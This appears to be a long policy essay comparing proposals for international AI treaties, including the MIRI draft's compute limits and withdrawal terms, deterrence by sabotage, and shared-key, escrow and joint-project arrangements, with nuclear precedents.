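Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They measure computing power in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and think a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. They think intelligence services could probably track one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

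Chip factories are easier to control because there are so few. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build what it would need for superintelligence.

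By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit in the MIRI draft and had published the weights of many of them. The draft accepts that nobody can stop people using the published models, and tries only to prevent large-scale retraining.

The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by the same estimate, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced systems. An authority can interview these people and check where they work, but it can't remove what they know.

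Electricity supply is most useful to inspectors as a clue that a site may house many AI chips. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellite images can show the power lines that a site of that size requires. The same lines can serve an aluminium smelter, so a state can keep its power stations without causing alarm.

A member that lost its chips and factories would still have latent capability in its engineers, copied model weights and electricity. Its breakout time would depend mainly on how soon it could get chips. Chips are the scarce input, as uranium was meant to be in the 1946 plan for atomic energy, and for now they come from far fewer places than uranium does.

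### Training limits and chip consolidation

The MIRI draft of November 2025 limits the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.

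Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities so that these limits could be enforced. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in 12 days and 10,000 in a little over one day.

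Those times are very short compared with a nuclear breakout time, but exceeding the limit would not by itself be a catastrophe. The limit is cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The catastrophe threshold is therefore a guess, so the authority can't tell a departing member exactly how many chips would be safe to keep.

An executive council, starting with the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed rules. A surprise inspection would also need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own soil.

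The draft also includes measures to limit capability before any member leaves. The council may cap the world's production of AI chips so that no member builds up a stock that would shorten its breakout time. Sales of chip-making equipment need the council's approval, which depends partly on how likely the buyer is to withdraw. A government that talked openly about leaving might therefore lose access to the equipment it would need afterwards.

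### Leaving under Article XV

Article XV lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, the test in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must also send all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable, under supervision.

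A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep its enrichment plants, so leaving brings it closer to a bomb. Under Article XV, a state would have less AI capability after leaving than as a member. It would keep its small sets of chips, its researchers and any model weights it had copied, but it would lose the data centres that might be running its hospitals' software.

A state that withdrew would also remain subject to "protective actions" under Article XII. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, the member should try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its reasons and stop when the threat has ended. It may not occupy territory permanently or try to change the government, which is close to the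 idea of an authority that can attack a site but not occupy a country. The other members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such strict terms. If one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. A country might also join, build up a chip industry with other members' help and then withdraw. In an essay on states outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft, adds that states that withdraw are an outsized risk because members would hold most of the world's AI chips. The terms are also meant to protect a departing state, since others have less reason to attack it if it has visibly given up its clusters.

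Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record" of withdrawal clauses. They do not claim the clause would always work, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They also describe stronger methods that their draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that would permanently shut down the other country's clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.

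### Problems with the withdrawal terms

Article XV creates a commitment problem much like Ukraine's. The member gives up its clusters within a year, then must rely indefinitely on the others' promise to use force only against superintelligence projects. An attacking state decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the council works by consensus, an attacker on the council could probably block a finding against itself.

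Certification is also difficult because inspectors can count the chips that leave a country but can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a model or that researchers have stopped thinking about how to build one. A council that wanted to obstruct a departure could therefore keep asking for more proof. *Article XV*, a parallel version of the clause on the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, has an international agency supervise the process and doesn't mention the council. That would be better for a state in a dispute with the United States or China, provided that the agency was independent of both.

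The terms would also bind members very unequally. Because the draft does not limit nuclear weapons or armies, either of the two founding members, the United States and China, could leave, keep its data centres and deter the others from bombing them, while a country such as Brazil or Kenya could not. A member's ability to leave would still depend on its military strength, as before.

A defender of the draft could reply that the remaining members need protection too, and that a state leaving for ordinary reasons does not need to build superintelligence. This is a good reply when the dispute is over contributions or trade, but a weaker one when a member leaves because it thinks another country is cheating. That member would have to surrender its chips just when it believed a rival was using its own.

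### A shorter treaty with an easier exit

Finke would make leaving easier. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke does not ask a departing member to hand over its chips.

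He bases the notice period on an emergency in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would need to be free of the treaty within that time to stay ahead. Under the MIRI draft, a member would instead spend 12 months dismantling its clusters and would have to rely on Article XII to stop the outsider.

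Finke wants the withdrawal clause mainly because such an outsider might exist. If every country able to build frontier AI had joined, he would leave the clause out, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which nobody could leave for about 14 years. That treaty slowed battleship building, but Japan gave notice in time to leave at the first opportunity, and the naval race then resumed.

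His survey of other treaties also includes the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, under which a withdrawing state that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict ends. This rule would be dangerous in an AI treaty because the authority could keep a member from leaving by attacking it.

An expiry date may be the safest exit for a weak member, because it can wait for the treaty to end without defying anyone. But expiry also frees every other country, including the most reckless, and Finke notes that AI companies could spend the last months preparing to speed up. He thinks preserving sovereignty is important because a state that sees no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. For a treaty that depends on inspections, this risk of cheating may be the best argument against Article XV.

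### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain one another without a central authority. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying and then secretly sabotage the training process. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself.

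Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on how exposed data centres are. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and spies or hackers could still reach it. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. They also reject a national project to win a monopoly, since China, for example, would not let the United States finish one unopposed.

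| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension | No central treaty |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months | None needed |
| What the state keeps | No large clusters or chip-making equipment | Its existing capability | Whatever its rivals tolerate |
| Main restraint afterwards | Sanctions, sabotage or strikes | Reputation | Sabotage or strikes |

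Under deterrence by sabotage, a state's ability to damage other countries' AI protects it as much as having its own AI does. In principle, the same could be true under a global authority. A member with no advanced AI of its own might deter the authority from using force if it could disable the authority's data centres. But disabling them could also shut down the monitoring that protects everyone else.

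This kind of deterrence also suits great powers much better than small ones, which may be unable to sabotage anyone. And it depends on rivals agreeing about which projects are intolerable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a slightly better office assistant may look much like one that will produce something far more dangerous.

Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leading state could reduce the risk of preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A global authority with the best AI systems would have to convince its members of the same thing. It would probably be most believable if it allowed an early departure that it could easily have stopped.

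### How retained AI ages

An AI system loses value much faster than a rifle or a plutonium stockpile if other people's systems keep improving. A rifle from 1990 still works much as it did then, and plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years.

One way to measure AI capability is by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Suppose the authority keeps developing AI and this length doubles every four months, while a member must freeze its own systems. After two years, or six doublings, the authority's systems can complete tasks 2^6 = 64 times as long as before. If both started with tasks that take a person one working day, the authority's systems could now complete, unaided, a task that takes a person about three months.

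Four months is close to some recent estimates, but the gap is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would give a gap of about 290-fold after two years. The UK AI Security Institute's later estimate of 4.2 months, for a stricter version of the measure, would give about 52-fold. The seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025 would give only 11-fold. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and its tasks are mostly computer work, so a 64-fold gap in task length does not imply a 64-fold gap in military strength.

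Still, a frozen member's exit threshold would rise each year as the authority's forces improved, so it would have a reason to leave early, like a member on a disarmament schedule.

Meanwhile, continued research could lower the number of chips needed to train a catastrophic AI system. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI to a third each year. Suppose a member needs 1,000 chips to run its defences, and 5,000 would be enough to train a catastrophic system. If new methods leak out, the 5,000 falls to about 1,700 after one year and 560 after two. The 1,000 chips that were once safe to leave with the member would then be enough to train a catastrophic system. Its defences might also need fewer chips by then, but they would face better attacking systems.

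Under a universal halt, neither threshold has to change. A two-year-old system would compare as well with the authority's as it did on the day the halt began, because the authority would have stopped too. For members that may want to leave, this is a strong argument for choosing a prohibition over a monopoly. The argument depends on the research ban being effective, because better methods could raise capabilities even if nobody used more chips.

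The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects chips outside the coalition to break down and become obsolete, and the coalition would not sell replacements. If a state that left the coalition somehow kept 1,000 chips and lost a fifth of the remaining ones each year, it would have about 330 after five years. Members could replace theirs, so even under a perfect halt, the state that left would slowly fall behind in how much AI it could run.

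### Sovereign compute and open models

Governments that worry about depending on foreign AI can build data centres under their own control, often called sovereign compute, or use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Both offer some protection against a supplier cutting off service, but they offer less to a state leaving a global authority.

Chips kept at home still work if a foreign cloud company closes a country's account. But under the MIRI draft, the authority would know where every large cluster was, and would want them concentrated partly so that it could disable them if necessary. A national data centre is also a fixed target that can't be defended against the fastest missiles, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. It is more like the three tank depots than the scattered local units. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make their own AI chips, which would help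 them replace lost ones, but few countries could afford the factories or obtain the machines.

Open models are much harder to take away, and they may also be fairly good. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is a rough, indirect measure of how far open models lag. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a seven-month lag is a little over a threefold gap in task length, which a member might tolerate.

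The lag stays at seven months only while someone keeps publishing new models. If publication stopped on the day a member left and the authority continued development, the gap after two years would be 31 months, or more than 200-fold. A state can't count on a foreign company to keep publishing its best models, particularly if the authority forbids it.

An open model also needs chips to run on. Sixteen H100s might serve a ministry, but probably not a national health service. They could still be useful for defence, since the software that helps an interceptor drone recognize its target can be small enough to run on the drone. Scher and colleagues want to allow AI for specific purposes such as self-driving vehicles, so a member might be able to keep such narrow military systems while giving up large-scale training. For a country with suitable terrain and willing reservists, these systems could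 add more protection than a large data centre would.

A published model gives a withdrawing country no advantage over others, though, and the authority can run the same model on far more chips. If an open model could cause a catastrophe by itself, every country would have it, so no rule about withdrawal would help.

### Enforcement without soldiers

Conscripts' reluctance to fight helped the Yugoslav republics leave. An authority that relied on machines would have fewer people who could refuse to fight.

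Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to hand more decisions to automated systems, because a force without them would lose to one that had them. If they are right, a global authority would face the same pressure. In the earlier coercion model, the member with more arms was safe because the centre had a 40% chance of success and would suffer losses of 60 from fighting. Suppose machines that don't desert raise the chance to 50%, and fewer soldiers' deaths reduce the losses to 40. The centre would then expect a net gain of 10 from using force, instead of a net loss of 20.

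The member can also automate its defence. Unlike some local units in Croatia, its drones would not change sides when their home town did. If they brought the centre's chance of success back down to 40%, the centre would break even on using force, because it would still be risking fewer of its own people. The member would then be at the exit threshold rather than safely above it.

The MIRI draft contains a milder form of automated enforcement. It would allow chips with a remote shut-off, which the council could use if it could not verify what the chips were doing. This is much better than bombing a data centre because nobody need die, but it also makes coercion easier. If a member's banks and hospitals depended on those chips, the council could threaten to turn them off the week after the member gave notice of withdrawal, and carrying out the threat would not depend on a general's willingness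 to obey.

Automation probably would not remove human reluctance entirely. Officials would still have to give the orders and engineers would have to keep the systems working, and either group might refuse or talk to journalists. Machines are also better at destroying things than at governing a hostile city, so a long occupation would still need people. No secession has yet faced a largely automated army, so it is unknown how much difference automation would make. But soldiers' reluctance has protected people with few weapons, and a member planning for the next fifty years would be unwise to assume that this protection will last.

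### Talks up to December 2026

Governments are still far from negotiating any of these rules. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' accounts are nearly the same, except that China calls it an AI dialogue.

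On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue with China. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them. He also said they would keep competing. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He and President Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

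In September, 22 other leaders made a wider call for an international institution, which is not binding either. Scher and colleagues, whose draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest starting with hotlines and shared information. The American and Chinese plans are roughly at that stage. Either government can stop attending a dialogue or answering an alert line at any time, so the two have not yet needed to discuss what a country would have to give up to leave a treaty.

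## Shared, dispersed and escrowed capability

A treaty could avoid part of this dispute over what a departing country gives up if nobody had sole control of the dangerous capability. The authority and its members could each hold a key to it, divide its plants among themselves, leave it with a trustee or own it through regional groups. Governments already share nuclear technology in all these ways.

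### Several keys

From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that neither country could fire alone. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

NATO's nuclear sharing follows a similar principle. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several allied countries, including Germany, Italy and Turkey. American troops guard the bombs and the president controls the codes that arm them, but the host's own pilots would drop them. The host can refuse to fly, but its veto is weaker than the American one because the United States could use other aircraft or missiles, while the host cannot arm the bombs without the codes.

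A country that hosts American nuclear bombs would probably lose them if it left NATO. When France left the alliance's military command in 1966, the United States withdrew the warheads it had kept for French forces in Germany. France could accept this easily because it had already built its own warheads.

During the failed coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik air base, where the United States is thought to have kept about 50 bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. Nobody threatened the bombs, but a host country that wanted them could surround the vaults and then try to bypass the locks, much as Ukraine might have done with its missiles.

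Keys can also be mathematical. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the point where a line crosses an axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret because any number of lines pass through it, but any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret. If the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine, six holders have to cooperate.

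Suppose nine governments hold shares and any six can unlock a capability. If each has an independent 20% chance of agreeing to a misuse, the chance that at least six agree is about 0.3%. If each has an independent 70% chance of agreeing to a necessary use, the chance that at least six agree is only 73%. Requiring eight would make misuse almost impossible but cut the chance of approving a necessary use to 20%.

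This rule gives a departing member some protection. It can block the use of the capability against itself if three of the other eight members also refuse to unlock it. But its share still works after it leaves, and could help five other members unlock the capability. The remaining members could issue new shares, but they would also have to destroy every copy of the capability that the old shares could unlock.

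### Plants in several countries

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop uranium centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, now has an enrichment plant in each of the three countries and another in the United States. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments has to agree unanimously on sensitive matters, such as who may receive the technology.

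Each Urenco host country physically holds a plant, while its partners can veto the company's decisions. If the Netherlands left, its plant and engineers would stay where they were. The Dutch would then have nuclear latency, and their partners would have similar plants, much like the hosts in the 1946 dispersal plan. Urenco has never faced a hostile departure, so nobody knows how well its vetoes would work in one.

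Sharing the technology did help it spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. A French plant now runs Urenco-type centrifuges as "black boxes", meaning the operator can use the machines without learning how to make them. A host country that seized such a plant could enrich uranium for years but would struggle to replace machines as they failed.

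### Britain's departure from Euratom

Britain also belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which regulates civil nuclear material in the European Union. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns all "special fissile materials" under its safeguards, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Article 87 gives whoever properly possesses the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to duties such as accepting inspections. A power company could therefore burn fuel that formally belonged to the Community.

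Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, but the old rules applied until the end of that year. The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) then had to separate the two sides:

- Article 83 ended the Community's ownership of special fissile material in Britain and transferred it to whoever already had the right to use it.
- Where the user was in an EU country, the Community kept several rights, including the right to have the material moved to stores that the European Commission could supervise.
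- Article 81 required Britain to run a safeguards system as effective as Euratom's.
- Article 84 gave Britain the Community's inspection equipment on British soil, at the value in the Community's accounts.

Article 82 required Britain to keep the promises Euratom had made to other countries about nuclear items in Britain, or to make other arrangements with those countries. Britain also signed new nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia and amended its existing agreement with Japan. Without these, trade in fuel and reactor parts could have stopped, since American law, for example, forbids most such exports to countries that have no agreement. A further agreement with Euratom itself closely follows the old arrangements, according to Reuters Events' *Final Brexit impact on nuclear supply chains remains unclear*. The article dates the signing to 24 December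 2020, a week before the agreement took effect.

On 1 January 2021 the fuel in a British reactor had a new legal owner but had not moved. British police had guarded it throughout. If Britain had refused to respect the Community's remaining rights, the Community could have gone to court or restricted trade, but it had no force that could collect the material.

Britain's departure from Euratom took nearly four years even though almost everything favoured it. Both sides wanted the power stations to keep running, and the EU had no army to stop Britain. Britain had possessed nuclear weapons since 1952, and Euratom's safeguards did not cover military material, so leaving gave it no new means of causing a catastrophe. The IAEA, which was independent of both sides, could keep inspecting civil sites. A state leaving a universal authority might have no outside inspector to reassure its neighbours.

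A country without nuclear weapons might leave in anger with tonnes of separated plutonium in its stores. A rule that gives ownership to whoever already uses the material would let it keep enough for many bombs. The other members would probably demand the plutonium first, and the country would have much the same reason to refuse as Britain would have had if the EU had threatened it.

### Capability held in trust

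A member could instead place its reserve arms in escrow, with a third party that would return them if the member left.

The closest nuclear example is a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which the IAEA has owned since 2019 as insurance against fuel supply failures. It holds enough to fill one large reactor. Member states can buy from it if their normal supply fails and they meet the agency's safeguards conditions. Kazakhstan stores and guards the uranium, while the agency decides on sales. The reserve protects a country against losing its supplier but not against the agency, because a state that left the agency would no longer be eligible to buy.

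An escrow protects exit only if the trustee returns the property even when its owner is unpopular. From 2018 Venezuela's government sought the return of about 31 tonnes of gold held at the Bank of England. Britain then recognized a rival leader as president, and the English courts spent years deciding who could give orders about the gold. A global authority could similarly recognize the opposition party in a departing state and tell the trustee to wait for that party's instructions.

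If the trustee has 30 days to return a member's missiles and the authority's troops can arrive in ten, the missiles will come too late. Returning them as soon as the member gives notice of leaving would help, but the authority might attack the convoy carrying them.

Nepal found a better arrangement at the end of its civil war in 2006. Maoist rebels locked about 3,500 weapons in containers at their own camps and kept the keys. United Nations monitors watched the containers with cameras and alarms, and the national army locked up an equal number. Either side could have taken its weapons back within hours, but the other side would have known. Neither side returned to war, and by 2012 the army had taken over the rebels' weapons.

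This worked partly because both sides locked up weapons, although the army kept many more outside the containers. It also depended on the weapons being rifles. Returning a warhead from escrow would put the departing member above the catastrophe threshold on the day it leaves, so escrow suits only arms that members could safely own anyway. Its main benefit is letting neighbours see that nobody is preparing to use them.

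### Regional groups

Several members that are each too weak to leave alone could hold a capability together. In the earlier example, with an exit threshold of 10 units and a catastrophe threshold of 14, a member with 4 units could not resist the authority. Three such members acting together would have 12, enough to leave without reaching the catastrophe threshold. A fourth would bring the group to 16, so larger groups are not always safer.

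The group protects its members only if they leave together. If one member wanted to leave the authority and the other two wanted to stay, it would again have only its own four units, and its former partners might help to coerce it. A group could also become a small version of the authority, particularly if one country held ten of the 12 units.

Recent proposals for regional AI projects respond to countries' dependence on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic gave European organizations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company restored their access on 1 July. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) argue that mid-sized countries should therefore build advanced models together. The partners would be guaranteed access to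 the models and a say in how they were trained.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case and advises such a partnership to use as little computing power as possible in non-member states. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and the EU 5%. Pooling would not close that gap, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to techniques that let data centres in different countries train one model together. Developers have not yet shown that the newest of these techniques work at the largest scale.

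In one common form of this training, each site works on a full copy of the model and the sites exchange updates from time to time. A departing partner could then keep a complete and fairly recent model. This would make leaving easier, but if the model was dangerous, any host could cause a catastrophe alone. Splitting the model so that no site has all of it would prevent this, but it would require much more traffic between the sites.

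### Joint AI projects on the CERN or Intelsat model

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for joint AI projects. Spain left it at the end of the 1960s and rejoined in 1983 without alarming anyone. By leaving, Spain lost its say in running the accelerators, but CERN publishes its results, and nobody could use them to coerce a former member.

A joint AI project would have to keep its most valuable result, the model's weights, secret. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers how a "CERN for AI" might give its members access to a model, and calls transferring the weights securely "an extremely challenging problem". The project can cut off a departing member in seconds if members only connect to the model over a network, but a member that has the weights can keep using it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws the same distinction.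 Even with the weights, a departing member might lack the chips to run the model. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, recommends using at least 64 chips, four times as many as the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

The blueprints differ in how much AI capability they would leave outside the project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single body do all advanced AI research above a set level, which would leave a departing member with very little capability of its own. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. National representatives would govern it, with votes partly weighted by investment. It would not have a monopoly, and countries could keep their own AI companies.

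Forethought, a research organization, prefers the example of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system. According to its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60% of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. The members jointly owned the satellites, but each could own its ground stations and use the project's inventions freely. In 1973 new terms capped the American vote at 40% and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. The United States had accepted in 1964 that it would have to renegotiate, because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink.

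Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and eight allies would found the project and ban large training runs outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or enforcing the agreement, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

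Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take at least six of the nine founders. These measures are meant mainly to stop the United States from seizing everything once the project has built AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and that several governments should share control so that they can oppose one that turns authoritarian.

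The draft treaty has no clause on leaving. Members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A country outside the project would still get limited access to its models and a share of the profits if it did not train large models without permission or attack members. A founder that left and met these conditions might qualify. But the project would own the models, so the founder would keep only any data centres on its territory and one-ninth of the parts needed to unlock the weights.

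Those data centres would not give any one ally as many chips as the United States would have. If the eight other founders shared their half equally, each would have about 6% of the project's chips, an eighth of the American share. Some allies have better leverage outside the project. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to supply the machines that print advanced chips. This leverage would weaken once the United States had enough chips, so an ally might lose most of its bargaining power just as the project succeeded.

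If each founder had a 1% chance each year of using its switch by mistake or out of spite, the project would have about a 9% chance of an unnecessary shutdown. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says the United States might reject shared switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would be easier for the United States to accept because its allies couldn't stop the chips it owned.

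### Four tests

The following judgements are rough. They assume a serious dispute, since almost any of these arrangements works among friends.

| Arrangement | Can a member resist coercion? | Is it unable to cause catastrophe alone? | Does it gain nothing by moving first? | Can others inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several keys | Only if the authority needs its key, or its friends' keys | Yes, until someone bypasses the lock | No, a host may seize the weapon | Yes |
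| Plants in several countries | A host may, given time | No, if it can convert its plant | Only if the plants are equal and slow to convert | Yes |
| Arms held in trust | Only after it gets them back | Yes, if the trustee holds only safe arms | Mostly, if everyone deposits arms and alarms work | Yes |
| Regional group | Only if its partners support it | Only if no partner has the whole capability | No, a partner may seize the shared capability | Yes, if the group admits outsiders |
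| Joint AI project | Only if it controls chips or vital supplies | Only while the weights stay split | No, the largest host has most to gain | Data centres yes, copied weights hardly |

Of the arrangements in the table, holding arms in trust works best, provided that the trustee returns them quickly enough, but these arms are also the least dangerous capabilities listed. The arrangements for dangerous capabilities are weaker mainly because whoever has physical possession can ignore the agreement. A treaty can give nine governments a vote on what happens in a building, but the host country supplies the guards and the electricity. Once the host's soldiers are inside, the other eight governments have to persuade the host to withdraw them or fight it.

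Possession matters even more for AI than for a missile. Two keys can protect a missile for decades because its owners hope never to use it, but holders of an AI model want to use it every day, and ordinary systems have to decrypt the weights to run it. The host could copy the weights at that moment, and the parts held in the other capitals would no longer protect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights at a few sites where outsiders can check the defences against insiders, but warns that security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop.

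A more promising approach is to make possession useless without regular help from others. Black-box centrifuges do this slowly, because they wear out. Chips that need a fresh licence could do it quickly, and unlike a shutdown signal, a missing licence can't be jammed. But a large data centre could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day, so the licences would have to expire about once a day. Whoever issued them would then have the same power over a departing member's hospitals as a remote shut-off gives.

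The treaty could let any one of several members renew the licences. A departing member would then need only one ally to keep its hospitals running, but a cheat would also need only one to keep a prohibited training run going. Requiring three of nine members to agree would make both harder. The right number depends on whether a departing member is likely to find more support than a cheat, and the designers would have to guess this before they knew who would leave or why.
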